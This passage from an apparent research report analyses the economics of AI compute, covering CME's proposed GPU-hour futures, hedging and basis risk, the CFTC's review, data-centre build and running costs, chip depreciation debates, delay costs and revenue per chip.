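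Comparing each type of contract with itself over time is less sensitive to these problems. In the Silicon Data figures that 钛媒体 reported, 12-month contract prices rose 22% between May and November 2026 and 24-month prices rose 14%. If both had started at $4.00, they would have ended at $4.88 and $4.56, and the implied rent for the second year would have risen only 6%, to $4.24.

Few people can do even this much, because most long contracts are private. A futures market would publish a price for each future month.

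### How a futures contract works

A futures contract is an agreement to trade something on a later date at a price fixed now. The exchange standardises everything except the price, so that any buyer can deal with any seller.

Suppose a data-centre owner sells an AI start-up a contract for 730 GPU-hours in June at $6.00 an hour. The contract is settled in cash, so the owner does not deliver any GPU time under it. In June, the two compare the $6.00 with a published rental index. If the index is at $5.00, the start-up pays the owner the $1.00 difference on 730 hours, or $730. If it is at $7.00, the owner pays the start-up $730. The contract protects the owner against falling rents and the start-up against rising ones, but each gives up the gain it would have made if rents had moved in its favour.

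The buyer and seller don't need to trust each other, because a clearing house stands between them, takes a deposit called margin from both, and transfers gains and losses daily as the price moves. Either side can leave early by making the opposite trade with anyone else in the market.

Futures prices for successive months form a forward curve. An appraiser with such a curve could value a block of compute without guessing future rents, by multiplying each month's price by the hours available, subtracting running costs, discounting the result and adding up the months. The right discount rate would be close to the interest rate on safe government debt, because the owner could lock in those prices by selling futures, and the prices already reflect the risk of falling rents.

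### CME's two contracts, and a hedge

In August 2026 CME Group, a large American exchange company, announced futures on the rent of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. Under the terms in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for a twelfth of a year. The price moves in steps of one cent an hour, or $7.30 per contract. The contracts settle in cash against Silicon Data indexes, which track on-demand prices, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*. CME planned to list 36 consecutive months, so a trader in October 2026 could in principle have fixed a price for September 2029.

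Suppose an owner has 1,000 B200s to rent out on demand next June. The June futures contract trades at $6.50 per GPU-hour, and the owner sells 1,000 contracts, which cover 730,000 GPU-hours. The price is invented, and the example assumes the owner rents out every hour at exactly the index price.

| Index in June | Rent from customers | Gain or loss on futures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | $3.285 million | +$1.460 million | $4.745 million |
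| $6.50 | $4.745 million | 0 | $4.745 million |
| $8.50 | $6.205 million | −$1.460 million | $4.745 million |

The owner ends up with $6.50 an hour in every case. A trader who isn't a member of the exchange would pay only $6,850 in fees, at $5.50 to trade each contract and $1.35 to settle it. An AI developer that expects to rent 1,000 B200s in June would instead buy the contracts to fix its costs.

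The hedge is less exact when some of the chips stand idle. At 80% utilisation, the owner sells only 584,000 hours to customers. With 1,000 contracts, total income would be $4.09 million if the index fell to $4.50 and $3.50 million if it rose to $8.50, so the owner would lose from a rise in rents. Selling 800 contracts instead would fix the total at about $3.80 million. But the owner has to guess utilisation in advance, and futures on the price of an hour don't compensate for unrented hours, which tend to increase in the same slumps that push down rents.

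Hedging all 48,000 chips in the 100-megawatt block for a year would take 576,000 contracts, which also creates a cash problem. If the price for every month then rose by $1, the owner would have to pay the clearing house about $420 million almost at once, but the higher rents that offset the loss would arrive over the following year. An owner without a large credit line could run out of money even though the hedge was working as intended. A new market might also have too few buyers for that many contracts.

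### Why a GPU-hour has no storage link

For goods that people can store, today's price limits the futures price. Suppose a gold bar costs $1,000, a one-year loan costs 5% and a year in a vault costs $10. The futures price for delivery in a year can't stay much above $1,060. If it were $1,100, traders would borrow money, buy gold, store it and sell futures, making a safe $40 on each bar until their trades closed the gap. If the futures price were far too low, people who already held gold would sell it and buy futures instead.

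Nobody can make this trade with GPU-hours. Unused hours can't be stored, so a trader can't buy cheap hours in December and deliver them in June. Electricity on a grid is much the same. In a footnote on earlier markets, the *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) from the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quotes an older description of electricity, which "must be used or consumed on an as-needed basis."

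Without storage, the futures price for June has to rest on what traders expect June's rent to be, plus or minus a premium for bearing risk:

futures price = expected rent + risk premium

If the expected rent is $6.00 but owners are keener to insure than customers are, owners may have to sell futures at $5.70. The premium is then −$0.30, and the futures price is too low as a forecast of the rent. If customers are keener to insure, it is too high.

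The same feature makes the curve informative. A gold curve mostly reflects interest and storage costs, while an H100 rental curve could slope steeply down if traders expected newer chips to make the H100 obsolete, or have a hump in months when they expected a shortage. An H100 curve extending three years ahead would amount to a public forecast of how fast an old chip loses its earning power, which lenders who take chips as collateral badly need.

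Futures prices are still tied to present prices in some ways. Anyone who buys a chip gets all its future hours, so the sum of futures prices over a chip's life, minus running costs, shouldn't stay much above the price of a new chip for long. This limits the total but doesn't set the price for any single month, and the limit is loose while chips are hard to buy. Customers can also move some work from an expensive month to a cheap one, such as a training run that can wait a few weeks, but they can't delay a chatbot's replies.

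### When the index and the owner's rent diverge

The hedge in the table works perfectly because the example assumes that the owner's rent always equals the index. In practice the two can move apart, a danger traders call basis risk. Both Finance Magnates and EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) warn of it, because rents vary by chip, location and contract terms.

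CME has not proposed a GB300 contract, so the owner of the 100-megawatt block would have to hedge with B200 futures, which could lose money at the same time as the block. In the last full week of November 2026, the implied rental price of the B300, the GB300's close relative, fell 5.7%, while the B200's rose 4.7%. If those changes were applied to Silicon Data's prices of $7.59 and $6.94, the owner would lose about $15 million in rent over a month and another $11 million on the futures. One week of one series is not much evidence, and the two chips' prices usually rise and fall together, but the gap between generations can change quickly when labs want the newest hardware.

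Contract length creates a similar mismatch. Between October 2025 and March 2026, one-year H100 contracts rose by about 65 cents an hour while SemiAnalysis's composite index fell by four cents. A start-up renewing a contract for 1,000 H100s that March would have faced an extra $5.7 million a year, and futures bought on the composite as a hedge would have lost a little money. Silicon Data's index uses different inputs and might have done better, but an on-demand index is always an indirect hedge for someone who rents by the year.

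Traders measure the damage with the correlation between changes in the rent and changes in the futures price, written ρ. It is 1 if the two always move in step and 0 if they are unrelated. The hedge that leaves the least risk sells

ρ × (volatility of the rent ÷ volatility of the futures price)

A chip owner can make their income less volatile by selling GPU-hour futures against their chip time. At the ratio of futures to chip time that reduces volatility most, the share of the original volatility that remains is √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the owner's income and the futures price. If ρ is 0.8, the hedge removes 40% of the volatility. If ρ is 0.5, it removes only 13%, which may not be worth the trouble. The correlation has to be about 0.95 before a hedge removes two-thirds.

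### The regulator's review

CME Group (2026) announced a launch date of 5 October, subject to regulatory review. On 21 August the CFTC published its request for comment, with dozens of questions about compute markets but no proposed rules. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026) points out that the federal AI Action Plan favours better financial markets for compute, but the CFTC has little experience regulating this kind of asset.

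A US exchange can list a new futures contract either by certifying that it meets the rules or by getting the CFTC's approval. Either way, the contract must be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Under its guidance for cash-settled contracts, the CFTC considers whether the settlement price is reliable, public and timely, and whether it is based on enough trading.

The October launch did not happen. *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME would not have approval in time. The CFTC then extended its review of the two contracts to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" and its open consultation, according to EconoTimes. On 23 October, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*).

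How the extended review ended is unclear. Other exchanges were still waiting after it for permission to list compute futures. On 18 November, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) named Nodal and Architect among them. Intercontinental Exchange also plans contracts, which would settle against Ornn's index. If several of these markets open, each with a different index, traders may split between them and leave all of them thinly traded.

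People in the United States can already trade something similar. Duffy complained in August that CME faced a long review although Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on the outcomes of events, already offered a comparable product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). An event contract typically pays a fixed sum if a stated outcome occurs, such as a price finishing above a certain level. That suits someone with an opinion about where rents are going, but it is a clumsy hedge for a data-centre owner, because the payout is fixed while the owner's loss grows as rents fall.

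### The case for a compute market, and the doubts

The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said in a statement carried by Markets Media that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute." The economic argument for such a market doesn't depend on a race. Data-centre owners lose when compute rents fall and AI developers lose when they rise, so each can insure the other, and speculators can take on the risk that neither wants.

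The CFTC's request cites an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the AI chips installed by the end of 2025 provide between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion of computing services a year. Bandi also argues that the price of compute reflects both the cost of chips and energy and how much AI applications produce. A public forward curve would let power companies and chip makers see what traders with money at risk expect AI demand to be in two years.

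Cheaper borrowing is perhaps the most practical benefit. Don Wilson argues that tools for managing risk would lower the cost of capital (Kutler 2026, *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*). A bank that lends against a data centre has to allow for a collapse in rents. If the owner has sold futures covering three years of output, the bank can count on more of the income and may accept a lower interest rate. On a $3 billion loan, a rate one percentage point lower would save $30 million a year. Wilson's reasoning is sound, but the saving would be small wherever basis risk was large. Wilson's trading firm, DRW, also stands to gain from these contracts because it backs Silicon Data.

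Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the CFTC received more than 100 responses to its request. Some came from firms with a stake in the outcome. Lai (2026) reported in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* that Ornn asked the CFTC to apply existing law flexibly while keeping protections against manipulation and distorted settlement prices. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group linked to a crypto trading platform, supported futures on both chip rents and token prices. It suggested limits on positions and borrowing, and wanted the CFTC to allow several indexes as long as each is reliable.

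The Hyperliquid group also wants perpetual futures, which never expire. Regular payments between buyers and sellers, called funding, keep a perpetual's price close to the current index. A company with a continuing need for chips could hold one position instead of replacing an expiring contract every month, though it couldn't know the funding payments in advance. Perpetuals are much less useful than dated futures for valuing a block of compute, because they produce a single price near today's rent and no prices for future dates. They therefore add almost no information about rents in 2028.

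The CFTC sets out the main objections in its own request. Most deals are private, and the industry hasn't agreed on a standard commodity. A few large sellers may also have enough pricing power to distort a settlement index.

That last concern is more serious in a shortage. Suppose one provider's posted rate makes up a quarter of an index. If the provider raises its rate from $3.00 to $3.60, the index rises by 15 cents, and a provider that had bought 50,000 contracts beforehand would make about $5.5 million. Ordinarily, overcharging would drive customers away, but a provider whose chips are all rented can raise its posted rate without losing a sale. An index of completed trades is harder to manipulate because somebody has to pay the higher price, though two friendly firms could still arrange a few deals during the period that counts. The CFTC asks whether exchanges should have to share information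 with every provider whose prices enter an index. Limits on the size of positions would also help by making manipulation less profitable.

Oil, gas and electricity also had local prices and powerful sellers, and all now have large futures markets. But their standard grades and delivery points took years to establish, and oil doesn't become obsolete as chips do. A B200 contract could become widely traded just as customers are moving to the next chip. Prices for distant months may be especially unreliable, because an exchange can list contracts for 36 months even if nobody trades the last 30. Prices for 2029 might then be based on a few trades or on the exchange's own estimate.

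Cash-settled futures also don't supply chips to buyers who need them. In the sold-out market of early 2026, a start-up holding such futures would have received money if the index rose, but it would still have had no machines, while large labs with long leases would have kept theirs. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to settle in cash at first because delivering computing capacity is difficult. Compute Desk, which publishes compute prices, plans to spend part of its $45 million in new funding on technology for physical delivery, which would let a buyer hold a contract to expiry and receive working chips.

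## What capacity costs to build and how long it keeps its value

A company that can't rent 48,000 chips on acceptable terms can build a data centre and fill it. The cost of doing so roughly limits what an existing block of chips is worth to buyers who can wait for construction, since few of them would pay much more than that. In 2026 this limit kept changing with the price of memory.

### Replacement cost by component

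Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a frontier AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for land, the building, construction labour, and power and cooling equipment. At that rate, the 100-megawatt block costs about $4.4 billion, which covers 667 racks at roughly $4.5 million each and $1.4 billion for the site.

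Two breakdowns by the research firm Bernstein help divide that sum further. The first, which appears in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, covers GB200s and puts generators at about 6% of the total, transformers at 5%, and backup power and cooling at 4% each. The second covers Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, and implies that networking makes up about 14% of the price of a rack.

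| Component | The block, in $ million |
|---|---|
| Racks, without networking | 2,580 |
| Networking | 420 |
| Generators, transformers and backup power | 660 |
| Cooling | 180 |
| Building, land and labour | 560 |
| Total | 4,400 |

The split is approximate, because it applies percentages for two different chips to Epoch AI's total.

Bernstein's own total is higher. In June 2026 it estimated that a Blackwell data centre costs about $40.5 billion per gigawatt, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. That gigawatt includes all the power used on the site, and Bernstein estimates that racks draw about 78% of it. A block with 100 megawatts of computers would then need a 128-megawatt site, costing about $5.2 billion. A range of $4.4 billion to $5.2 billion is therefore reasonable for the block.

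Memory prices could easily push the cost outside that range. In June, Bernstein estimated that a rack of 72 Rubin chips would cost $9.1 million, including nearly $4 million for the processors and $3.2 million for memory and storage. Bernstein assumed that the price of the fast memory attached to the processors would rise from $16.60 a gigabyte to about $53 by 2027. 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reports that by October Bernstein had cut the estimate to $7.52 million, mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory and storage. For a 100-megawatt site with about 356 Rubin racks, that revision lowers the estimated cost by about $560 million.

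Prices for actual orders were still rising. In August, The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reported that Nvidia's largest customers had received notice of price increases, in many cases of more than 15%, on both Grace Blackwell and Rubin systems from early 2027. A 15% increase would add about $450 million to the cost of replacing the block. Anyone who already owns one gains, because competitors have to pay more to enter the market.

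### What it costs to run

Electricity is the largest running cost, but it is small next to the hardware. Epoch AI's yearly cost model uses a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, computers that average 71% of full power, and 14% extra for cooling and losses. On those inputs, the block's electricity costs about $59 million a year. It would cost about $150 million at the 15 cents Bernstein uses, with every machine at full power.

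The owner also pays for repairs, staff, insurance and property tax. About $200 million a year, or 48 cents per GPU-hour, should cover all of these plus electricity, even if electricity is expensive.

Epoch AI's model also spreads the cost of the hardware and the building over their lives, with interest. The full cost is $8.5 million per megawatt a year, which is $850 million a year for the block, or about $2.02 per GPU-hour. This is close to SemiAnalysis's $2.31 for a large cloud company that owns its GB300s. The result depends heavily on how long the chips last. If the hardware lasts three years, the cost rises to about $13 million per megawatt a year, or $3.10 per GPU-hour, and if it lasts seven, the cost drops to $7 million, or $1.67. Doubling the price of electricity would add only 14 cents per GPU-hour.

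### The block's present value over five years

To compare the construction cost with future income, an appraiser discounts each year's income to what it is worth today:

present value = Σ (rentₜ − running costₜ) / (1 + *r*)^*t* + resale value / (1 + *r*)^*n*

Here *t* counts the years from 1 to *n*, and *r* is the discount rate. At 12%, a dollar received in one year is worth 89 cents today, and one received in five years is worth 57 cents. A rate this high suits rental income that isn't guaranteed.

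The table starts from the $3.2 billion a year that the block would earn if fully rented at November's index price. Rents stay flat in one case and fall 30% a year in the other. All amounts are in billions of dollars, before running costs and assuming no resale value.

| Year | Flat rent | Worth today | Falling rent | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 2.86 | 3.20 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 2.55 | 2.24 | 1.79 |
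| 3 | 3.20 | 2.28 | 1.57 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 2.03 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 1.82 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Total | 16.0 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

Subtracting running costs of $200 million a year, which have a present value of $0.7 billion, leaves $10.8 billion if rents stay flat and $6.2 billion if they fall. After the replacement cost is also subtracted, the owner gains between $5.6 billion and $6.4 billion with flat rents and between $1.0 billion and $1.8 billion with falling ones. Selling the site after five years for half of its $1.4 billion cost would add $0.4 billion in present value.

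At this starting rent, the owner of a $4.4 billion block breaks even as long as rents fall by no more than about 49% a year. If the block cost $5.2 billion, the limit is about 40%.

The starting rent is the weakest assumption. At 80% utilisation, the block is worth $4.8 billion after running costs in the falling-rent case, which is in the middle of the replacement-cost range and leaves no clear profit. Even if the block were fully rented and rents stayed flat at April's B300 price of $4.03, recovering $4.4 billion would take almost four years.

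Long contracts also point to a lower value. Cape Fear Advisors found that contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price of about $40 million per megawatt a year. At those rates, the block would earn $1.0 billion to $1.9 billion a year. After running costs, five years of that income is worth $2.9 billion to $6.1 billion at a 12% discount rate. A reliable tenant would justify a lower rate, but even at 8% the bottom of the range is only $3.2 billion. Some of these deals may date from before the rise in rents, or count megawatts differently. Still, owners and tenants who commit for five years seem to value a block at roughly what it costs to build, rather than twice that.

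### The dispute over useful life

Companies spread the price of a chip over its expected useful life, usually in equal yearly amounts, instead of charging it all against profit in the year they buy it. Each year's charge is called depreciation. For the block's $3.0 billion of hardware, depreciation is $500 million a year on a six-year schedule and $1 billion a year on a three-year one. The owner pays the supplier the same amount either way, but the longer schedule adds $500 million to reported profit in each of the first three years.

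Google and Microsoft lengthened their depreciation schedules from three years to six, and Meta went from three to five and a half, according to the newsletter COAI. The investor Michael Burry estimated that such changes would understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion through 2028. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, he expected the chips to be hopelessly outdated in two or three years. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* cites a warning in the *Economist* that cutting server lives to one or two years could take $2 trillion to $4 trillion off the valuations of big technology companies.

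The critics had a precedent in Bitcoin mining, though an imperfect one. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) cites an estimate that mining machines had an economic life of 16 months because more efficient ones kept arriving, while miners depreciated them over five years. The Bitcoin network issues new coins at a fixed rate however many machines compete for them, so each better machine takes income from the older ones. By contrast, the market for AI computing can grow, and old and new chips can both earn more if it grows fast enough.

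Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that the A100 chips the company shipped six years earlier were still fully utilised. Blockworks' *Friday charts* attributes this to a cascade, in which the newest chips train models for a year or so and then move to inference. But COAI points out that a fully utilised chip isn't necessarily a valuable one. An owner will keep an A100 busy at any rent above its running cost, even if that rent never repays the purchase price.

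Revenue is better evidence. According to a report by the analyst Azeem Azhar, cited by Blockworks, AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. Azhar concludes that the spending "just about clears the depreciation hurdle." The remaining $4 billion also has to pay for electricity, staff and interest. The depreciation figure is itself based on the disputed schedules. If chips lasted three years instead of six, depreciation would nearly double and the industry would have lost money.

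### Testing both sides against the H100

The rents of 2026 favoured the longer schedules. One analysis put them between 9% and 143% above a straight six-year schedule. The H100's one-year contract prices, which averaged about $3.05 in the first half of 2023, allow a simple version of that test. If the rent had fallen in step with the chip's value in the accounts, it would have followed one of these paths, in dollars per GPU-hour:

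| Date | Actual rent | Six-year schedule | Three-year schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 0.51 |
| April 2026 | 2.40 | 1.53 | 0 |

The prediction of a two- or three-year life had failed even before the shortage. At its lowest point, in October 2025, the H100 still rented for more than three times what a three-year schedule implied. That rent was slightly below what a six-year schedule implied, and most of the later lead over that schedule came from the rise in rents. A lender running this test would have found six years about right that October and far too cautious the following April.

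Resale prices have also held up. Blockworks reports that the H100 kept nearly 80% of its original value and the A100 kept most of its value. However, these prices were set during a shortage, and new H100s didn't get much cheaper either. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for one in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

The GB300 may not last as well. Nvidia used to release a new generation every two years and announced in 2024 that it would move to one a year. DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that chips more than two generations old are unlikely to earn enough to pay for their power, cooling and space.

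Old chips can stay worth running for longer than that suggests, at least if power is plentiful. A chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds the 48 cents an hour it costs to run. If the rent started at $7.59 an hour and fell 30% a year, it would take nearly eight years to reach that level, or four if it halved every year. Higher rents take longer to fall that far, which is why SemiAnalysis argues that they extend useful lives. But most of the income arrives early in both cases, so a chip can have a long working life and still be a poor investment.

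If power is scarce, an old chip uses electricity that a new one could use. Its owner should then replace it once new chips would earn more after covering their own cost, which can happen long before the old chip's rent falls to 48 cents. The critics' case is strongest in this situation, although an owner can only make the swap if new chips are available and the building can support them.

### Whether the shortage is temporary

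Rents won't stay at their late-2026 level unless demand keeps up with supply. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew by a factor of about six. The slowdown might be partly a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026.

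Growth at that rate quickly makes any one purchase a small part of the market. If companies add one unit of computing power this year, 2.5 next year and 6.25 the year after, this year's chips will be about a tenth of the three-year total. Epoch AI found that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

Demand seems to have grown faster still. In its article on a compute crunch, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4 times a year. The number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year at Google and, by one estimate, across all providers. If both trends held, demand per unit of capacity would nearly triple each year.

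Token counts are a poor proxy for demand, though, because many of the extra tokens may come from small, cheap models. Epoch AI estimated that demand could be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, and that Blackwell chips could process 500 million to 20 billion at the end of 2025. These ranges overlap, so they are consistent with either a shortage or a surplus.

In early 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that three things would decide how long rents stayed high: how much capacity the new GB300 clusters added, whether shortages of memory and advanced chip production got worse, and whether the AI labs' revenue kept growing. It expected rents to rise, and for most of the year they did. The article also describes how a shortage can make itself worse, as cloud companies hurry to buy hardware before prices rise. This buying can also lead to a glut, because the orders arrive together after the panic has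 passed.

H100 contract prices fell for more than two years after the 2023 shortage. The unsold servers and falling B300 rents of late November 2026 could be the start of a similar decline, or a pause of a few weeks. The low price of five-year contracts suggests that buyers and sellers expect a decline eventually. The 30% case is therefore a better central assumption for an appraiser than flat rents. The broader H100 price index fell at about that rate between late 2023 and March 2026.

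### How technical progress changes a chip's value

Better chips lower the value of old ones because customers pay for computing work, whichever machine does it. Epoch AI estimates that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence range of 36% to 66%. If competition made providers pass the whole gain on to customers, the rent for a fixed amount of computing would fall by about a third each year. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips displaced older ones.

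By Bernstein's figures, one Rubin rack does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell rack, so about 190 Rubin racks could match the block's 667 Blackwell racks. At $7.52 million each, they would cost $1.4 billion instead of $3.0 billion. Once Rubin racks are easy to buy, nobody who mainly needs arithmetic should pay $3.0 billion for the older ones. The comparison is less reliable for producing long answers, which depends more on memory speed.

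Better models and software raise the output of chips that are already installed. Epoch AI reports that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Dividing the lowest figure, 9, by the yearly improvement in hardware, 1.49, leaves a sixfold gain, which comes from better models, better software and perhaps thinner profit margins.

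More output per chip doesn't always mean more income per chip, because the price of the output falls as well. Suppose software multiplies every chip's output by *A*, and a 1% price cut raises the quantity of output that customers buy by *e*%. With the same number of chips,

new rent = old rent × *A*^(1 − 1/*e*)

If output doubles and *e* is 2, rents rise 41%, because customers respond to cheaper AI by using much more of it. If *e* is 1, rents don't change, and if *e* is 0.5, they halve, because customers need fewer chips for nearly the same work. If demand is relatively inelastic for now, as SemiAnalysis believes, pure efficiency gains would lower chip owners' rents in the short run.

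A more capable model can also do jobs that no earlier model could do at any price, such as working through a large programming task unsupervised, and this increases demand for compute at every price. In 2026 rents rose even though the number of chips and the efficiency of software were both growing quickly, so new uses must have outweighed both. This growth in demand is the best reason to think an old chip can hold its value despite better competitors, but it depends on models continuing to improve in ways that customers will pay for. Old chips also miss some of the benefit, because the largest new models may not fit in their memory.

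### Carnegie's model and the cost of delay

The calculations so far assume that the block starts earning at once. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models the effect of a delay. Its example is a new 100-megawatt data centre of GB200s, owned by a hyperscaler that pays for it with its own cash. The paper compares ten countries to advise governments on attracting such projects.

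The model covers construction, hardware, running costs, taxes and revenue over 12 years. Chips initially rent for $10 an hour with 70% utilisation, rents fall as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces the hardware every four years. The value of the business at the end of the 12 years is set at eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The discount rate is 6% after inflation. Each country's result is the average of a case where the owner waits for a grid connection and a case where on-site gas generators supply power in the meantime.

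A typical US site is worth about $10 billion in this model. A one-year delay costs $543 million, or more than 5% of the total. Of the other setbacks in the table, only a longer delay costs more:

| Change | Loss in value, $ million |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Loss of state tax incentives | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
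| Price of gas turbines doubles | 168 |

The loss from a delay is small compared with the nearly $200 million a month the site would earn when it first reached full capacity. This is because a delay in the model mostly moves the whole project back, including the purchase of the chips. The owner gets the same income a year later but also pays most of the bills a year later. At a 6% discount rate, receiving $10 billion a year late costs about $566 million, almost exactly the model's result. The 5% loss therefore comes largely from the discount rate, and at a 12% rate it would be nearer 11%.

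The $10 billion figure is less reliable. The starting price of $10 an hour came from on-demand listings in May 2026, when deals for the newer B300 had recently closed at about $4. The total also depends heavily on the final valuation, which alone adds about $4 billion to today's value for every $1 billion of average yearly earnings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is much less certain than cost and that the trends are more useful than any single figure. The finding that delay costs more than expensive electricity doesn't depend much on the exact total, since electricity is less than 5% of revenue in their baseline.

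### Why powered capacity commands a premium

Connecting a large site to power takes much longer than installing chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US project needs about 18 months to start operating with its own generators or 30 months with a grid connection, and then another year to reach full capacity. Averaged across the two routes, their estimates for starting operation are 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Individual projects vary far more. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts running in 13 months, while the data-centre company Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai.

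A buyer of a finished site with working power skips this wait. By Carnegie's figures, avoiding an 18-month delay is worth $877 million, or over 60% of the $1.4 billion that the block's site costs to build. A buyer could therefore pay about $2.3 billion for the site and be no worse off than if it had built one. Developers accept expensive gas generators for the same reason, since even if turbine prices doubled, the increase would cost less than a three-month delay.

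The premium can be much larger for a company that already has its chips. In Carnegie's model, the hardware usually arrives when the site is ready. If 48,000 chips sat in a warehouse for a year instead, the owner would already have paid for them, and they would be getting older. If rents were falling, the owner would lose the first and highest-earning year of income, worth $2.7 billion after running costs. If rents stayed flat and the chips still worked for five full years afterwards, the loss would be about $1.2 billion. A company in that position should be willing to pay far more for 100 megawatts of power than the electricity or the building costs.

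The premium for powered capacity is paid for the site, so it can outlast the chips, but only if the site can house their replacements. A Rubin rack draws up to 220 kilowatts, compared with about 150 for a GB300 rack. DSHR's Blog argues that data centres now being built are unlikely to accommodate Nvidia's next major generation of racks, and calls it laughable to expect a building to last through seven generations. An owner may be able to refit the cooling and power distribution, but this costs money and takes the site out of service. A buyer paying the premium should check how many kilowatts each rack position can supply and cool, as well as the site's total megawatts.

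## What revenue per chip shows, and how much of it belongs to the chip

A company that rents chips to run AI models has to sell the output for more than the rent, so revenue per chip is a rough ceiling on what it can afford to pay. But that revenue also depends on the model, the staff who built it and the brand it is sold under, so only part of it reflects the value of the chips.

### From tokens to dollars

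A seller's income from one chip is

revenue per GPU-hour = tokens per second × 3,600 × price per token × utilisation

Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* works through the example of an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour in July 2026. At 1,000 tokens a second, the chip can produce 3.6 million tokens an hour, which sell for $3.24 at $0.90 per million. That is 50 cents more than the rent. If the chip has work only half the time, revenue drops to $1.62 and the seller loses $1.12 an hour. The seller breaks even at about 85% utilisation.

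*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) gives SemiAnalysis's measurements of a newer chip, the B300, running DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The chip processed about 1,000 tokens a second with basic software. That rose to about 8,000 when the software spread the model over many chips and ran prefill and decode on separate groups of them, and to about 14,000 when the model also predicted several tokens at once.

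At current prices, the cost of the same request varies widely by model. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, or 5.2 cents for the request. Galaxy found five companies selling the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.74 and $3.48, or 1.7 cents for the request. The cheapest seller charged a quarter of that input price. If its output price was also a quarter, the request cost 0.4 cents.

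Labs seldom publish their own models' throughput, so the table uses the R1 measurements for both. Its figures are in dollars per GPU-hour at 50% utilisation, assuming the benchmark counts input and output tokens together.

| Tokens a second | V4 Pro, cheapest seller | V4 Pro, common price | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 3.48 | 10.40 |
| 8,000 | 6.96 | 27.84 | 83.20 |
| 14,000 | 12.18 | 48.72 | 145.60 |

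On the same chip at the same throughput, Opus brings in three times as much revenue as V4 Pro does at its common price, entirely because customers will pay more for Opus.

The figures in the lower rows are far too high for Opus, though. At $83.20 an hour, the 100-megawatt block would earn $35 billion a year, more than Anthropic's total revenue in the first nine months of 2026. R1 is probably much easier to serve than current frontier models, and real prompts are often far longer than 8,000 tokens.

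Customers also pay more for speed, but generating tokens faster for each customer reduces a chip's total output. Galaxy found one model selling on the same hardware for $0.56 per million tokens at 50 tokens a second and $4 at 125. The faster service's price is about seven times as high, but the seller earns no more per chip if total output falls to a seventh.

The margins of companies that sell open-weight models suggest a more realistic figure. Galaxy, which invests in compute markets, puts those margins at 45–50%, so revenue is about twice the cost of compute. A B300 rented at November's price of $7.59 an hour would therefore bring in about $15 an hour. To earn that at V4 Pro's common price, a company would have to sell an average of about 2,000 tokens a second from the chip, counting idle hours.

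### Caching, batches and free users

Users of coding agents pay much less than list price per token, because most of the input is cached and cached input is cheaper. Nishball and colleagues report that their firm's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, involves about 300 input tokens for each output token. More than 90% of the input is read from the cache, at a tenth of the usual input price. They estimate that Opus 4.7 cost an average of $0.99 per million tokens, compared with list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output.

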